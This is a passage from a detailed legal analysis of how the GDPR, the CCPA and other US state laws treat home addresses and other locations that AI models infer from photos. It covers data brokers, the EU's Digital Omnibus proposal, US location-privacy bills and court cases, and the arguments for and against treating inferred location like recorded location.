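No company is known to sell exactly this, but some sell parts of it. PPC Land's *Privacy group files complaint against AI surveillance service* describes Whitebridge.ai, a Lithuanian company that scrapes social media and sells AI-written "reputation reports" on individuals that include photos. noyb complained to the Lithuanian regulator in September 2025. Earlier, the American company Clearview AI scraped faces from the web for a search engine it sold to police. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* argued that the GDPR applied to this collection although Clearview operated from the United States. The French, Italian, Greek and Dutch regulators later agreed, and each fined the company at least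 €20 million.

The broker is a controller, and no exemption applies to it. Its only plausible lawful basis is legitimate interests, which should fail at the third step, the balancing test, because the woman has no dealings with the broker and wouldn't expect a company to work out her address from her sunset photo and sell it. Clearview is good but imperfect authority for this, because its database held biometric data, a special category with its own ban, and an ordinary home address isn't special category data.

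The broker must notify her within a month, or by the first sale if that comes sooner. It would argue that this takes disproportionate effort. In 2019, Poland's data protection authority rejected that argument from Bisnode, which had taken the details of more than six million people from public registers and notified only those whose email addresses it had. Bisnode argued that posting letters to the rest would cost too much, and the authority replied that the company had their postal addresses. The authority fined Bisnode about €220,000, though a Warsaw court later told it to reconsider the amount. Of the roughly 90,000 people Bisnode did notify, more than 12,000 objected, which suggests that many of the others would have objected too.

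A broker that sells inferred addresses could write to people at those addresses, but many of the letters would go to the wrong home, since Postma and Ramalho found that no model could reliably pinpoint the exact spot. A letter telling a stranger that a company believes a named blogger lives there would itself be a small privacy breach. The broker could instead send a message to her blog account, which is cheaper and more likely to reach her.

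If the woman learns of the entry, she can demand a copy, object, and insist on erasure because the broker had no right to the data. The broker must also tell its customers about the erasure unless that is impossible or disproportionate. Enforcing these rights can be slow. In the Whitebridge case, noyb (2025) complained that the company had answered access requests by asking for an electronic ID that most people in the EU don't have. The company's stated reason was that AI makes it easy to forge documents. According to the complaint, the company did not handle the requests or correct the errors. An anonymous blogger must also prove to the broker that the account is hers.

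California regulates this broker more closely than it regulates the chatbot company. A broker of this size is a covered business and must register with the state. The address is an inference and probably geolocation data, as it is for the platform. The broker doesn't have to write to her, because a registered broker that didn't collect the data from her can generally rely on the state's public register and its own privacy policy to give notice.

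She can opt out of the sale and ask what the broker holds. She can also use the state's deletion platform, which brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days since August 2026. One request reaches every registered broker, so she doesn't need to know that this one exists. But the platform compares details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, so a broker that holds only a blog name and a guessed address may find no match and delete nothing.

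### A landscape linked to nobody

Finally, suppose the photo shows only a lake and some hills. A software developer finds it in a folder with no names, accounts or captions and asks a model where it was taken. The model names the lake.

This answer is about a lake and relates to no identifiable person, so the GDPR doesn't apply. Under the CCPA it isn't personal information, and it can't be precise geolocation because nobody is using it to locate a consumer. Privacy International's condition that the location be linked to a person rightly excludes this case, since otherwise a tourist who asked an AI to name a mountain would be processing personal data.

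The condition is easy to meet by accident, though. If the folder keeps the photographers' account names, the lake's location becomes information about where a particular user has been. The public collections that researchers use to test these models often keep such names, even for pictures of empty roads. The view alone can also identify someone. If the photo could only have been taken from the terrace of the one house on the shore, anyone who knows or can look up the owner has a good idea who took it. And if the developer later matches the picture to the woman's blog, he becomes a controller, unless he does so for purely personal purposes.

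### Results under the two laws

The table assumes that the chatbot company, the platform and the broker are large enough for the CCPA to cover them.

| | Stranger asks a chatbot | Platform, for advertising | Data broker, in bulk | Landscape linked to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR:** controller | Chatbot company; also the stranger if the exemption fails | Platform | Broker | None |
| Household exemption | Probably covers the stranger, not the company | No | No | Not needed |
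| Lawful basis | Legitimate interests, but not for finding a particular person | Consent | Probably none | Not needed |
| Notice | A public privacy policy, in practice | Before the inference | Within a month or by the first sale | None |
| Access, correction, erasure | Only if the company kept the conversation and can find it | Yes | Yes, once she proves who she is | None |
| **CCPA:** covered business | The company, not the stranger | Yes | Yes | No duties |
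| Inference (entry K) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Geolocation data | Perhaps, if linkable to her | Probably | Probably | No |
| Precise geolocation | Unsettled, probably not | Unsettled, probably not | Unsettled, probably not | No |
| Rights | Almost none in practice | Know, correct; probably delete from 2027 | Know, correct, opt out of sale, delete | None |

### Models that anyone can download

The chatbot analysis relied on a company running the model, and there is no such company if the man downloads a model such as Kimi K3 and runs it on his own machine. The household exemption probably covers him. The developer never receives the photo and doesn't produce the answer, so it isn't a controller or a processor for either. Recital 18 doesn't change this, because it applies the GDPR to those who provide the means for private processing only if they are already controllers or processors.

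Privacy International identifies gaps in responsibility for vision-language models, and its clearest example is open models. The developer has duties, possibly considerable ones, over any personal data it used in training. These duties don't help the woman, because the model can find her building without having been trained on any of her pictures.

The gap is narrow in one respect, because a platform or broker that runs an open model, or a company that hosts one for the public, has the same duties it would have with any other model. Only a private individual who runs his own copy falls outside the GDPR altogether, but he is also the person most likely to turn up at her door. The gap is a little wider in California, because the CCPA would not apply to him even if he put her address online.

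A developer could train an open model to refuse questions about people's homes before releasing it, but users with some skill can train the refusals out. Once the refusals are gone, the woman has to rely on laws against stalking and harassment, which generally require the man to have done more than find out where she lives.

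## Proposals to change what counts

The chatbot company's duties to the woman with the balcony depend on whether her address is personal data for a company that doesn't know her name. The European Commission has proposed a new definition under which it often would not be. California's legislators kept their general definition of personal information and tried to attach stricter duties to location. Most of these proposals were aimed at other problems, such as coded datasets and data brokers, so their effect on inferred location depends on their exact wording.

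### The Single Resolution Board case

The Commission's proposal builds on a dispute about a failed bank. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took over Banco Popular Español, and its shareholders lost everything. The SRB later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It kept their identity documents apart from their comments, gave each comment a code, and sent about 1,100 of them to the consulting firm Deloitte, which never had the key to the codes.

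Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, agreed. In 2023 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the EDPS's decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025 in *Case C-413/23 P*. According to eucrim, a journal on EU criminal law, the court corrected three errors. Opinions that identifiable people submit are personal data. Coded comments can be personal data for the SRB even if Deloitte can't tell who wrote them. And whether the SRB had to mention Deloitte depends on what the SRB knew when it collected the comments, not on what Deloitte could work out later.

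But the CJEU rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data are always personal data, whoever holds them, as *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, explains. Such data can be anonymous for a recipient that really can't trace them back to anyone, even by combining them with other information. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls this a relative approach, because whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR.

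Suppose the company that hosts the woman's blog replaces her account name with a code and sends her photo to an outside AI company to find out where it was taken. The host knows whose photo it is, so it must tell her when she uploads it that the AI company may receive it. The AI company could argue that its position is like Deloitte's, since it holds a coded item and no key. But a comment about a bank's valuation doesn't usually help anyone find its author, whereas the AI company has a model that can infer an address from the photo.

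The same reasoning could apply to a company that stores unlabelled photos but has never run a model on them, because running one would be cheap and the GDPR's test covers means that are reasonably likely to be used. But in tests, current models place only a small share of photos within 100 metres, a radius that in a city can still include dozens of buildings, and the company wouldn't know which answers were right. For most photos, then, the company can reasonably say that it has no realistic way to find the photographer, although that becomes harder to say as models improve.

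### The Commission's new definition

In November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend several of the EU's digital laws at once. It would add three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces:

- Information about a person is not necessarily personal data for everyone merely because somebody else can identify that person.
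- Information is not personal for an entity that "cannot identify the natural person to whom the information relates", given the means *that entity* is reasonably likely to use.
- Information doesn't become personal for that entity merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person.

The first sentence restates the SRB ruling. The second is narrower than the existing recital 26, which also covers the means that "another person" is reasonably likely to use. A company that can get a name only through someone else, like the German government in *Breyer*, could cite this difference to argue that the data it holds is not personal.

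The last sentence departs furthest from the case law. In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel*, the case on vehicle identification numbers, the CJEU took into account what a manufacturer's customers could do with its data, and it repeated the point in the SRB case. The Commission's wording would let the manufacturer disregard its customers' means of identifying the person. Under the accompanying recital, the information would be personal data only for recipients who have those means.

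None of the three sentences distinguishes recorded location from inferred location. An advertising company that holds a phone's movements under a code could rely on them, and so could a company that holds an address a model inferred from the skyline in a photo.

### A company that knows the address but not the name

If a company receives an unlabelled photo and its model correctly names the building, whether the company can "identify" the resident depends on the building and on what "identify" means.

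If the building is a detached house, the company can probably identify the owner even under the Commission's wording, because Austria's land register is public and an extract costs little. If the woman rents one of sixty flats, the company has a better case that it can't identify her, because there is no public list of tenants. It could send somebody to read the names on the doorbells, but few companies would, and the Commission's recital treats identification as unlikely where it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

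Identifying someone may not require finding their name, however. Recital 26 counts singling a person out as a means of identifying them, and the Commission didn't propose to delete that. "Whoever lives on the top floor on the west side" may describe only one household, so a court that gave weight to singling out would treat this address as personal data under either the old or the new wording. A company would reply that it has singled out a flat and knows nothing about who lives there.

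The change would matter most for the chatbot. A man gives the chatbot the sunset photo from the woman's blog, and it names her building. Under current law, the best argument that the address is personal data for the chatbot company is that the company gives it to someone who knows whose photo it is. The Commission's last sentence would remove that argument. The address would be personal data only for the man, and if he is merely curious, the household exemption covers him, so nobody would have a duty to the woman under the GDPR.

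The company would still struggle to argue that the GDPR doesn't apply if the man had typed the blogger's name into his request, because it could then identify her itself. Its argument would also be weaker if he had written that he wanted to find out where she lives. He would then be an actual recipient with an obvious purpose, and the word "merely" leaves a court some room to consider that. Whether the GDPR applied could therefore depend on how he phrased the question, even if the model gave him the same address.

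The new wording would make little difference to the other companies in the last section. A platform that stores an inferred address in a user's account already knows which user the address is linked to, and a broker that sells account names with probable home addresses is selling the link to a person.

### The response from regulators, governments and Parliament

In a joint opinion on 10 February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The EDPS's head, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said that it conflicted with the CJEU's rulings and that far less information would count as personal data under it. The authorities also objected to its form, saying that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not" (quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR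 definition*). The Commission had also wanted the power to set technical criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal, but the authorities said this would let it decide how far data protection law reaches.

*Simplification that Delivers* (2026), a report by CIPL, a privacy think tank attached to the law firm Hunton, recommends writing the relative approach into Article 4(1). It argues that an overly broad definition draws limited compliance budgets away from the risks that matter to people. That argument is reasonable for a recipient like Deloitte, which had no use for the commenters' names. It is a poor fit for a company whose product finds places, because the product itself creates the risk to the woman.

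The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, dropped the new definition early. In its text of 20 February 2026, the Council presidency deleted the definition and the Commission's power to set criteria, and asked the EDPB to write guidelines instead. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026, keeps the existing definition and adds a provision on pseudonymisation standards, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

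Under the Council's position, data can still be personal for one entity and not for another. The SRB ruling still applies, and in its text the presidency expected the EDPB's guidelines to cover when coded data "may no longer constitute personal data for certain entities". But without the Commission's last sentence, the argument from *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel* can still be used against the chatbot company.

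Parliament has not agreed a position, and final negotiations with the Council can't begin until it does. Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026) reports that Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member who is helping to draft the position, has said the reform shouldn't amend the definition of personal data. The civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June 2026, which largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused after a split inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

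The new definition therefore looks unlikely to survive, although a majority in Parliament could still revive it. The GDPR's definition stays as it is until the institutions agree on a text.

### Other parts of the Omnibus that touch on location

A draft of the Omnibus that leaked shortly before the Commission published it would have limited special category data to information that *directly* reveals a characteristic such as a person's health or religion. That would have undone much of the CJEU's ruling on the Lithuanian declarations, and a photo that a model identified as taken in a cancer clinic's waiting area would probably have lost its special protection. The published proposal left the change out.

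The published version includes an exception for special category data that turn up while a company develops or operates an AI system. The company must take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it finds. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the company must at least keep the data out of the system's outputs. White reports that the Council's position also allows sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards.

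This would partly solve the problem of the company that locates millions of photos and can't know in advance which come from clinics. The company could hold and process the stray clinic photos without breaking the ban. But it could not rely on the exception to tell a customer that a named woman was in the dialysis unit, because that answer is an output, or to run a service whose purpose was finding clinic visits.

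The Commission also proposed moving the rule on reading information from people's devices out of the ePrivacy Directive and into the GDPR where personal data are involved. Consent would still be required, with a list of exceptions. The rule would cover an app that reads a phone's GPS position or opens its photo library, but not a company that copies a photo from a public blog, because the company reads nothing from the person's device. The consent rule would therefore still apply to recorded location but often not to inferred location.

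### California's three bills

California legislators considered three bills that would have restricted what companies do with location data. Two relied on the CCPA's existing definition of precise geolocation, which uses a 1,850-foot radius.

Assemblymember Chris Ward's AB 1355 (2025) would have defined location information as information derived from a device that directly or indirectly reveals a person's location within five miles. Companies could have collected it only as needed to provide something the person had asked for, and could not have sold it.

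A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 200 times the area of the CCPA's circle and could hold nearly all of San Francisco. AI models' guesses that miss by a few kilometres fall outside the CCPA's circle but would have fallen inside the larger one, as would many estimates from IP addresses.

The words "indirectly reveals" would have helped the woman with the balcony, since a skyline reveals her address only to someone who can interpret it. But the bill still required the information to be derived from a device, so the CCPA dispute over that requirement would have continued. She would have had a new argument that a picture could count as information derived from a device, because the bill's examples included images from licence plate readers and facial recognition systems.

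The comparison with those images is imperfect. The operator of a licence plate reader knows where the camera is and uses the picture to find out who passed it, while the company with the balcony photo knows whose picture it is and uses it to find out where she was. A court could treat both as camera data that reveal a person's location, or it could decide that the bill was meant for fixed cameras whose positions were already recorded.

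AB 1355 did not become law. Ward's next attempt, AB 322, was easier to defend because it used the CCPA's own term, "precise geolocation", and banned businesses from selling such data. CalPrivacy's staff had recommended such legislation in 2025. A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 322, arguing that the CCPA already gives location two levels of protection.

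That describes the act accurately, but both the right to limit and the right to opt out of a sale depend on the consumer knowing about the company and contacting it. Most people have never heard of the brokers that hold data on their movements. The stronger objection to a ban is that it also blocks sales people have knowingly accepted, perhaps in return for a free app. Requiring consent before a sale would answer that objection and still protect people who know nothing about the sale. AB 322 failed in committee on 13 August 2026.

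AB 1542 would have banned the sale of all sensitive personal information, including precise geolocation. The Legislature passed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2026.

Neither AB 322 nor AB 1542 would have settled whether an inferred address is precise geolocation. If "derived from a device" is read narrowly, a broker could have kept selling addresses that a model inferred from photos, even though selling the same addresses taken from phones would have been banned. A ban would also have given a company whose whole business was selling inferred addresses a strong reason to litigate for the narrow reading. At present, classifying data as precise geolocation mainly gives consumers a right to limit its use, which few companies would go to court over.

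AB 1542 might still have protected some inferred locations through other categories on the CCPA's list of sensitive personal information. The list includes whatever a consumer's letters, emails and texts contain, except for messages addressed to the business itself. If the woman had texted the balcony photo to a friend, her phone company could not have sold the photo, however "derived from a device" is interpreted. The list also covers personal information that reveals someone's religious beliefs, so a broker selling the fact that a named man was at a small mosque every Friday would have risked breaking the law, even if a model had inferred it from his photos.

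Privacy advocates, as well as legislators who wanted to please industry, have used wording based on devices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns against location tracking, published a model for location privacy laws in 2025 that refers to data derived from a device. Drafters have mostly been trying to stop apps and brokers from trading in phone records.

### The states that ban the sale

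Five states now ban the sale of precise geolocation data: Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia. Maryland's law, passed in 2024, bans the sale of all sensitive data, much as AB 1542 would have done. Oregon amended its privacy act in 2025 to ban the sale of location data in particular, which is closer to AB 322.

All five use a radius of 1,750 feet, and their definitions refer to technology where California's refers to a device.

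| | Source of the data | Radius | Must the location be accurate? | Content of communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (no ban) | Derived from a device | 1,850 feet | No, an intention to locate is enough | Not excluded |
| Connecticut, New Jersey, Virginia | Derived from technology | 1,750 feet | Yes, and the data must "directly" identify the location | Excluded |
| Maryland | Derived from technology | 1,750 feet | Yes | Excluded |
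| Oregon | Technology such as GPS | 1,750 feet | Yes | Excluded |

A "technology" requirement is much easier to meet than a "device" requirement. A vision-language model is technology, and an address it produces is derived from it in the ordinary sense. The statutes give GPS coordinates as an example, followed by "other mechanisms" or, in Maryland, "other similar mechanisms". A company could argue that inferring a place from rooftops isn't similar to reading a satellite position, and this argument is strongest in Maryland. The other states' wording is broad enough to include a model.

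Oregon's definition poses the fewest obstacles to counting inferred location. It covers data that accurately identify a consumer's present or past location, or that of a device linked to the consumer, by means of technology. Because it lists the person separately from the device, it doesn't require proof that a device was tracked. "Past location" also fits a photograph well, since a photograph shows where someone was when she took it.

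Requiring a location to be accurate causes a different problem. Suppose a broker sells a million home addresses that a model inferred from public photos. The sale is probably illegal where the model found the right neighbourhood, but the ban doesn't cover a record that is two kilometres off, because it doesn't identify the person's location within 1,750 feet. Models still miss by more than that in most cases, so much of the broker's list could be lawful to sell because it was wrong, and the people living at the wrong addresses would bear the consequences. California's definition avoids this because it has no accuracy requirement.

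In Connecticut, New Jersey and Virginia, the data must also identify the location "directly". The photo alone doesn't do that, because somebody has to interpret it, but a broker's entry that gives the woman's account name and street address does. The ban would therefore cover a company selling the entry but not one selling the photo.

The exclusion for the content of communications is the other main obstacle. It clearly covers a photo in a private message, and a broker might claim that it also covers a photo on a blog, since a blog post communicates something to its readers. But the broker sells the address, which the model worked out from the content and the woman never communicated to anyone. If the exclusion extended to everything deduced from a message, a company could read its users' messages, note every place they mentioned and sell the list. It seems more sensible to read the exclusion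 as covering only the message itself, but no court is known to have ruled on this.

All five laws also exclude publicly available information, though their wording varies. If the blog is public, a broker in Connecticut or Maryland would argue, as one in California would, that an address inferred from a public photo is itself public. California's Attorney General rejected this argument for inferences from public records, but that opinion carries no authority in other states.

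The bans apply only to sales. Virginia's act defines a sale as an exchange of data for money, while the other four also include exchanges for anything else of value. A platform that infers its users' addresses and uses them to choose advertisements on its own pages doesn't sell them under either definition. The bans could more plausibly cover a company that charges customers to identify where photos were taken, because it provides locations for money. If the customer names the person in the photo, the payment looks more like a purchase of that person's location. If the customer doesn't name anyone, the company can argue that it sold the location of a building.

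## Arguments for and against treating inferred location like recorded location

Under the GDPR, a company that links an inferred address to a known person already has nearly all the duties it would have for a GPS record. Most of the disagreement is about the extra rules that lawmakers wrote with phones in mind, such as the ePrivacy Directive's consent rule, California's right to limit, and the state bans on selling precise geolocation. The other disputed case is an address that a chatbot states once and nobody stores.

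### Why the source might not matter

The main argument for equal treatment is that harm comes from somebody knowing where a person is, however they found out. Holder (2020), in *What We Don’t Know They Know*, makes this argument about inferences in general. He retells a story about the US retailer Target, whose software guessed from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant and sent her coupons for baby clothes. Her father complained to the shop, then apologised a few days later, after she had told him. Holder concludes that inferences can harm people's dignity and reputation as much as collected data can, and may also endanger their physical safety, so people should have as much control over inferences about them as the law allows.

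The harms listed in the EFF's 2026 survey of state location laws came from phone data. An advocacy group bought app data to track priests and outed one using his signals from the dating app Grindr. Privacy advocates posing as private investigators got access to a commercial tool and showed that it could follow a device from Alabama, which bans abortion, to a clinic in Florida. If the group had learned from the priest's photos which bars he visited, the consequences for him could have been the same.

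Recorded location data usually reveal much more than inferred location. Google's Location History logged a phone about 720 times a day, according to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a judgment on police access to those logs. Someone who posts three photos a week reveals at most three places, and chooses which. But one place is enough for a stalker to find someone if it is that person's home. The Court also rejected the idea that a few hours of location data are too little to matter, since a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be private. The argument from harm for treating the two alike is therefore strong for homes and clinics, and weaker for everyday movements, which a few photos can't reconstruct.

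Another argument is that companies can avoid a rule limited to metadata by inferring what they may not record. The EFF describes a similar problem with California's AB 45 of 2025, which restricts tracking only within 1,850 feet of a family planning centre. A broker can follow a woman's phone to the edge of that circle, pick it up again when she leaves, and easily guess where she went. The EFF proposes protecting every location, which would close this gap but wouldn't stop a company from deleting the coordinates in a photo and using a model to infer the location from the picture.

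Inferred location is currently a poor substitute for most of the location data that brokers sell. A broker couldn't replace GPS trails with locations inferred from photos, because models place most photos more than a kilometre from where they were taken. But a company could sell only the inferred locations it had checked against other records, and a ban on selling phone data would make those more valuable.

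People also have much less control over the visual clues in a photo than over its recorded coordinates. They can turn off the camera's access to their location, and many sites delete the coordinates anyway. But a picture of a skyline has to show the skyline, and people can't tell whether a model will use a railing, a kerb or the angle of the light to infer where a photo was taken. A photo that was safe to post in 2015 may not be safe now, and other people may have copied it since.

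Against this, the woman with the balcony didn't have to post her photo, whereas nobody can use a mobile phone without registering with masts. This difference may justify stricter rules for phone companies, but her decision to publish a photo of a view doesn't mean she chose to publish her address.

### What the American search cases add

The US Supreme Court has considered both inference and choice in cases about the police. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches, and a search for evidence generally requires a warrant. Under rulings from the 1970s, this protection did not cover information people had voluntarily given to a company, such as bank records.

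In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops had obtained a suspect's cell-tower records without a warrant. The records placed his phone only within a sector of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The government argued that data this coarse could not, on their own, put Carpenter at the scene. The Court rejected this argument because the police could combine the records with other information to deduce his movements in detail. It cited *Kyllo* (2001), which had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search" in a case where federal agents pointed a heat sensor at a house and drew conclusions about what was going on inside.

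In a commentary on *Carpenter v. United States*, Kaminski (2018) sees two changes in the Court's thinking. The justices accepted that ordinary data can become sensitive because of what people can infer from them. They were also starting to protect sensitive inferences, whatever data they came from.

*Chatrie* extended *Carpenter* to Google's records in June 2026. After an armed robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google first provided data without names on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building during one hour. The police then chose nine of them and received two hours of their location data, which showed some of them going to homes, a school and a hospital. Finally, Google named three people, including Okello Chatrie.

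Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search, even though it covered only two hours and Google held the data. The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Location History combined GPS with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, cell sites and IP addresses, so the record the Court protected was partly an estimate. The majority still treated it as more revealing than Carpenter's records, because it could place a phone within about 20 metres and suggest which floor it was on.

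The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn the feature on. The majority answered that Google had repeatedly prompted users to do so without telling them how often or how precisely it would record their location. By that reasoning, someone who posts a photo of a sunset hasn't agreed to reveal where she lives, since she had no warning at all.

But the analogy has limits. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not a chatbot company or a stranger. In both cases the police got private records from a company, while the woman's photo is on a public blog. In 1983 the Court held that police did not conduct a search when they used a beeper to follow a car on public roads, where anyone could have seen it. The *Chatrie* majority distinguished that case because the beeper was crude and the car stayed in public view. Justice Gorsuch, who reached the same result by treating the data as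 Chatrie's property, asked why an hour of digital tracking should be a search when an hour of tailing by an officer is not.

A police officer who recognises a street in a public photo probably hasn't searched anything. Running a model over ten years of somebody's public photos is closer to what worried the majority, which stressed how cheaply police could now reconstruct the past. No court is known to have ruled on that. The two judgments support the view that private records keep their protection even when police have to draw a conclusion from them, but give much less guidance on conclusions drawn from something a person has published. Private photos are a clearer case, because the majority compared Location History to the photographs and emails that people store with Google and reasonably regard as their own.

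### Journalism, free speech and ordinary viewers

The main argument against equal treatment is that people have long worked out where pictures were taken. Investigative journalists do it to check whether a video of an air strike shows the town in its caption. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Bellingcat ran 500 tests in June 2025 alone to compare AI models for this work. A rule requiring consent for every inferred location could stop a reporter from identifying the street where a soldier filmed himself.

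In the United States, such a rule might also violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011). Vermont pharmacies sold data companies records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. The companies analysed the records and leased reports to drug manufacturers, whose sales representatives used them to tailor their visits to doctors. Vermont restricted the sale and use of these records, and six justices struck the law down. *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, an article in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, quotes Justice Kennedy's statement that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Using a model to infer an address from a photo seems to be a way of creating information.

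Before *Sorrell*, this was an open question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc*, one federal appeals court had upheld nearly identical laws in Maine and New Hampshire because it saw them as regulating conduct rather than speech. *Sorrell* made that position much harder to defend.

But the Court did not rule out privacy laws. Vermont's law stopped drug marketers, but not others, from using the records, so it burdened particular speakers and a particular message. Inside Privacy reports that the justices were willing to assume that doctors had an interest in keeping their prescriptions confidential, but found that the law "is not drawn to serve that interest". Justice Kennedy suggested that a law allowing disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances would have been a different case. By that reasoning, a broad location law with exceptions for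 journalism would be easier to defend than a ban aimed only at advertisers. The GDPR already requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and the CCPA exempts the noncommercial activities of the press.

The comparison with ordinary viewers also doesn't account for how much easier it has become to locate a photo. *GEO-Detective* (2026) describes an AI agent that judges how difficult a photo is to locate, chooses a strategy and uses tools such as reverse image search. The paper notes that this used to take expert effort and that ordinary users can now do it. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in its location cases that the police could always follow a suspect but rarely did so for long because of the cost, and that people reasonably relied on that.

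### A law that covers everything

Others object that a law covering inferences has no obvious limit. *The law of everything* (Purtova, 2018) argued that data analysis would eventually connect almost any information to a person through its purpose or effect. One of its examples is a project on a street of bars in Eindhoven that recorded weather, noise and crowds to help prevent trouble. There, rainfall could be personal data. Purtova predicted that the GDPR would become "well-meant but impossible to maintain". Inferred location adds to the problem because almost any outdoor photo contains some clue to where the photographer stood.

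Purtova wanted to abandon the distinction between personal and other data rather than narrow the definition of personal data. All processing would then trigger some protection, which would be scalable. *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the ‘Law of Everything’* (2023) replies that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless. For example, a model that names the lake in an unlabelled photo has produced information about a lake rather than a person.

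Her warning also applies less to a rule about location than to a rule about inferences in general. A location rule would cover only conclusions about where an identifiable person is or has been, not guesses about their health, income or taste in music. Companies could know fairly easily whether they had inferred someone's location, although they might not know whose.

### Wrong guesses, and places nobody has looked for

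An inferred address may be wrong. Matsumi's draft paper *The Concept of Generated Personal Data* (2025) uses a distinction from a 2014 OECD expert meeting between *derived* data, which follow from other data by simple calculation, and *inferred* data, which depend on probability. In these terms, converting coordinates into a street address produces derived data, while guessing the address from a skyline produces inferred data.

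One of Matsumi's examples shows that a wrong inference can harm uninvolved people. In 2017 detectives sent DNA from a 1990 murder to a company that generated a "predicted face" from it, and in 2020 one of them asked to run that face through facial recognition. Anyone who resembled the picture could have become a suspect. A model that infers the wrong building similarly exposes the building's residents to suspicion, so the risk of error is a reason to regulate inferred location as well as a reason to treat it differently from recorded location. Recorded location isn't certain either. The data Google produced for geofence warrants generally included an estimate of each position's accuracy.

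Correcting a wrong address usually means disclosing the right one. A rule could avoid this by requiring the company to delete an inferred address once the person says it is wrong, since the company would lose only a guess. The rule would be harder to accept for recorded positions, which a company may need as evidence of a delivery or a journey.

A final objection is that an inferred location doesn't exist until someone infers it. The coordinates in a photo file exist whether or not anyone reads them, so a company can find, disclose or delete them. If the possibility of inference were enough, every company with a photo archive would be treated as holding its users' addresses. To answer a request for those addresses, it would have to run a model on all the pictures, which is what the users would want to prevent.

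This is a good reason not to impose location duties on archives, but it is a poor defence for someone who has run the model, because running it produces an address that someone then holds.

### Positions in between

In a 2019 article, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences. It would apply to high-risk inferences, such as those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation. Before drawing one, a controller would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it and why it is relevant to an acceptable purpose. The controller would also have to show that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

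This works well for the blog host that infers its users' home addresses to choose advertisements. The host would have trouble explaining why it needs to know which building they live in, and might not try. The case of the stranger who asks a chatbot about the balcony photo is much harder, because the company doesn't know why he is asking and so can't explain in advance why the answer is relevant to his purpose. The reliability test also works against the woman. Accuracy protects people from unfair credit scores, but it makes a model's answer more dangerous when a stalker is asking.

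The law professor Daniel Solove argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) for regulating use, harm and risk instead of listing types of sensitive data, because ordinary data can now be used to infer nearly everything on such lists, which makes them unworkable. Kaminski raised the same problem in 2018, asking why phone or bank records shouldn't also become sensitive if location does. Solove's approach easily distinguishes a tourist who wants the name of a mountain from a broker who sells the addresses of people photographed at a clinic, even if both use the same model.

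Solove's approach is harder to apply to the chatbot, because the company would have to judge the risk before it knew how the inferred location would be used, and a regulator would usually learn of the harm only after it happened. In the United States, a rule against one use of an inferred address, such as marketing, might also be too similar to Vermont's law.

Maryland's privacy act takes the approach that Solove criticises, a strict rule based on data type. According to the EFF, a company may process precise geolocation only if doing so is "strictly necessary" for a product or service that the same consumer requested. A directions app meets that test. In the balcony case, the man requested the service, not the woman, so the chatbot company could not lawfully produce her address if it counted as her precise geolocation and not as public information. That would protect her from the stalker,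 but the same rule could stop a human rights group from using a commercial tool to establish where a video was filmed.

The duties could instead start when someone stores an inferred location, sells it or uses it to act on a person. This would answer the objection about archives, because a company that had never run a model would have no such duties. It would also cover brokers that sell lists of names and probable home addresses. The EFF supports bans on selling precise geolocation partly because they remove a strong incentive to collect and store it, and they should also remove an incentive to infer it.

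But the chatbot company can answer the stranger without storing or selling her address, and the person who then acts on it is not a business. Lawmakers could add a fourth trigger, disclosing an identifiable person's location to someone else. That would cover the chatbot whenever the company had reason to know whose home it was naming, for instance because the man had typed her name. It would also cover the reporter and the soldier, so it would need an exception for journalism and research. The storage trigger, meanwhile, can cover too much. Researchers who store a model's guesses about thousands of public photos to measure its errors would owe duties to every photographer whose account name was in the dataset, even though they aren't trying to find any of them.

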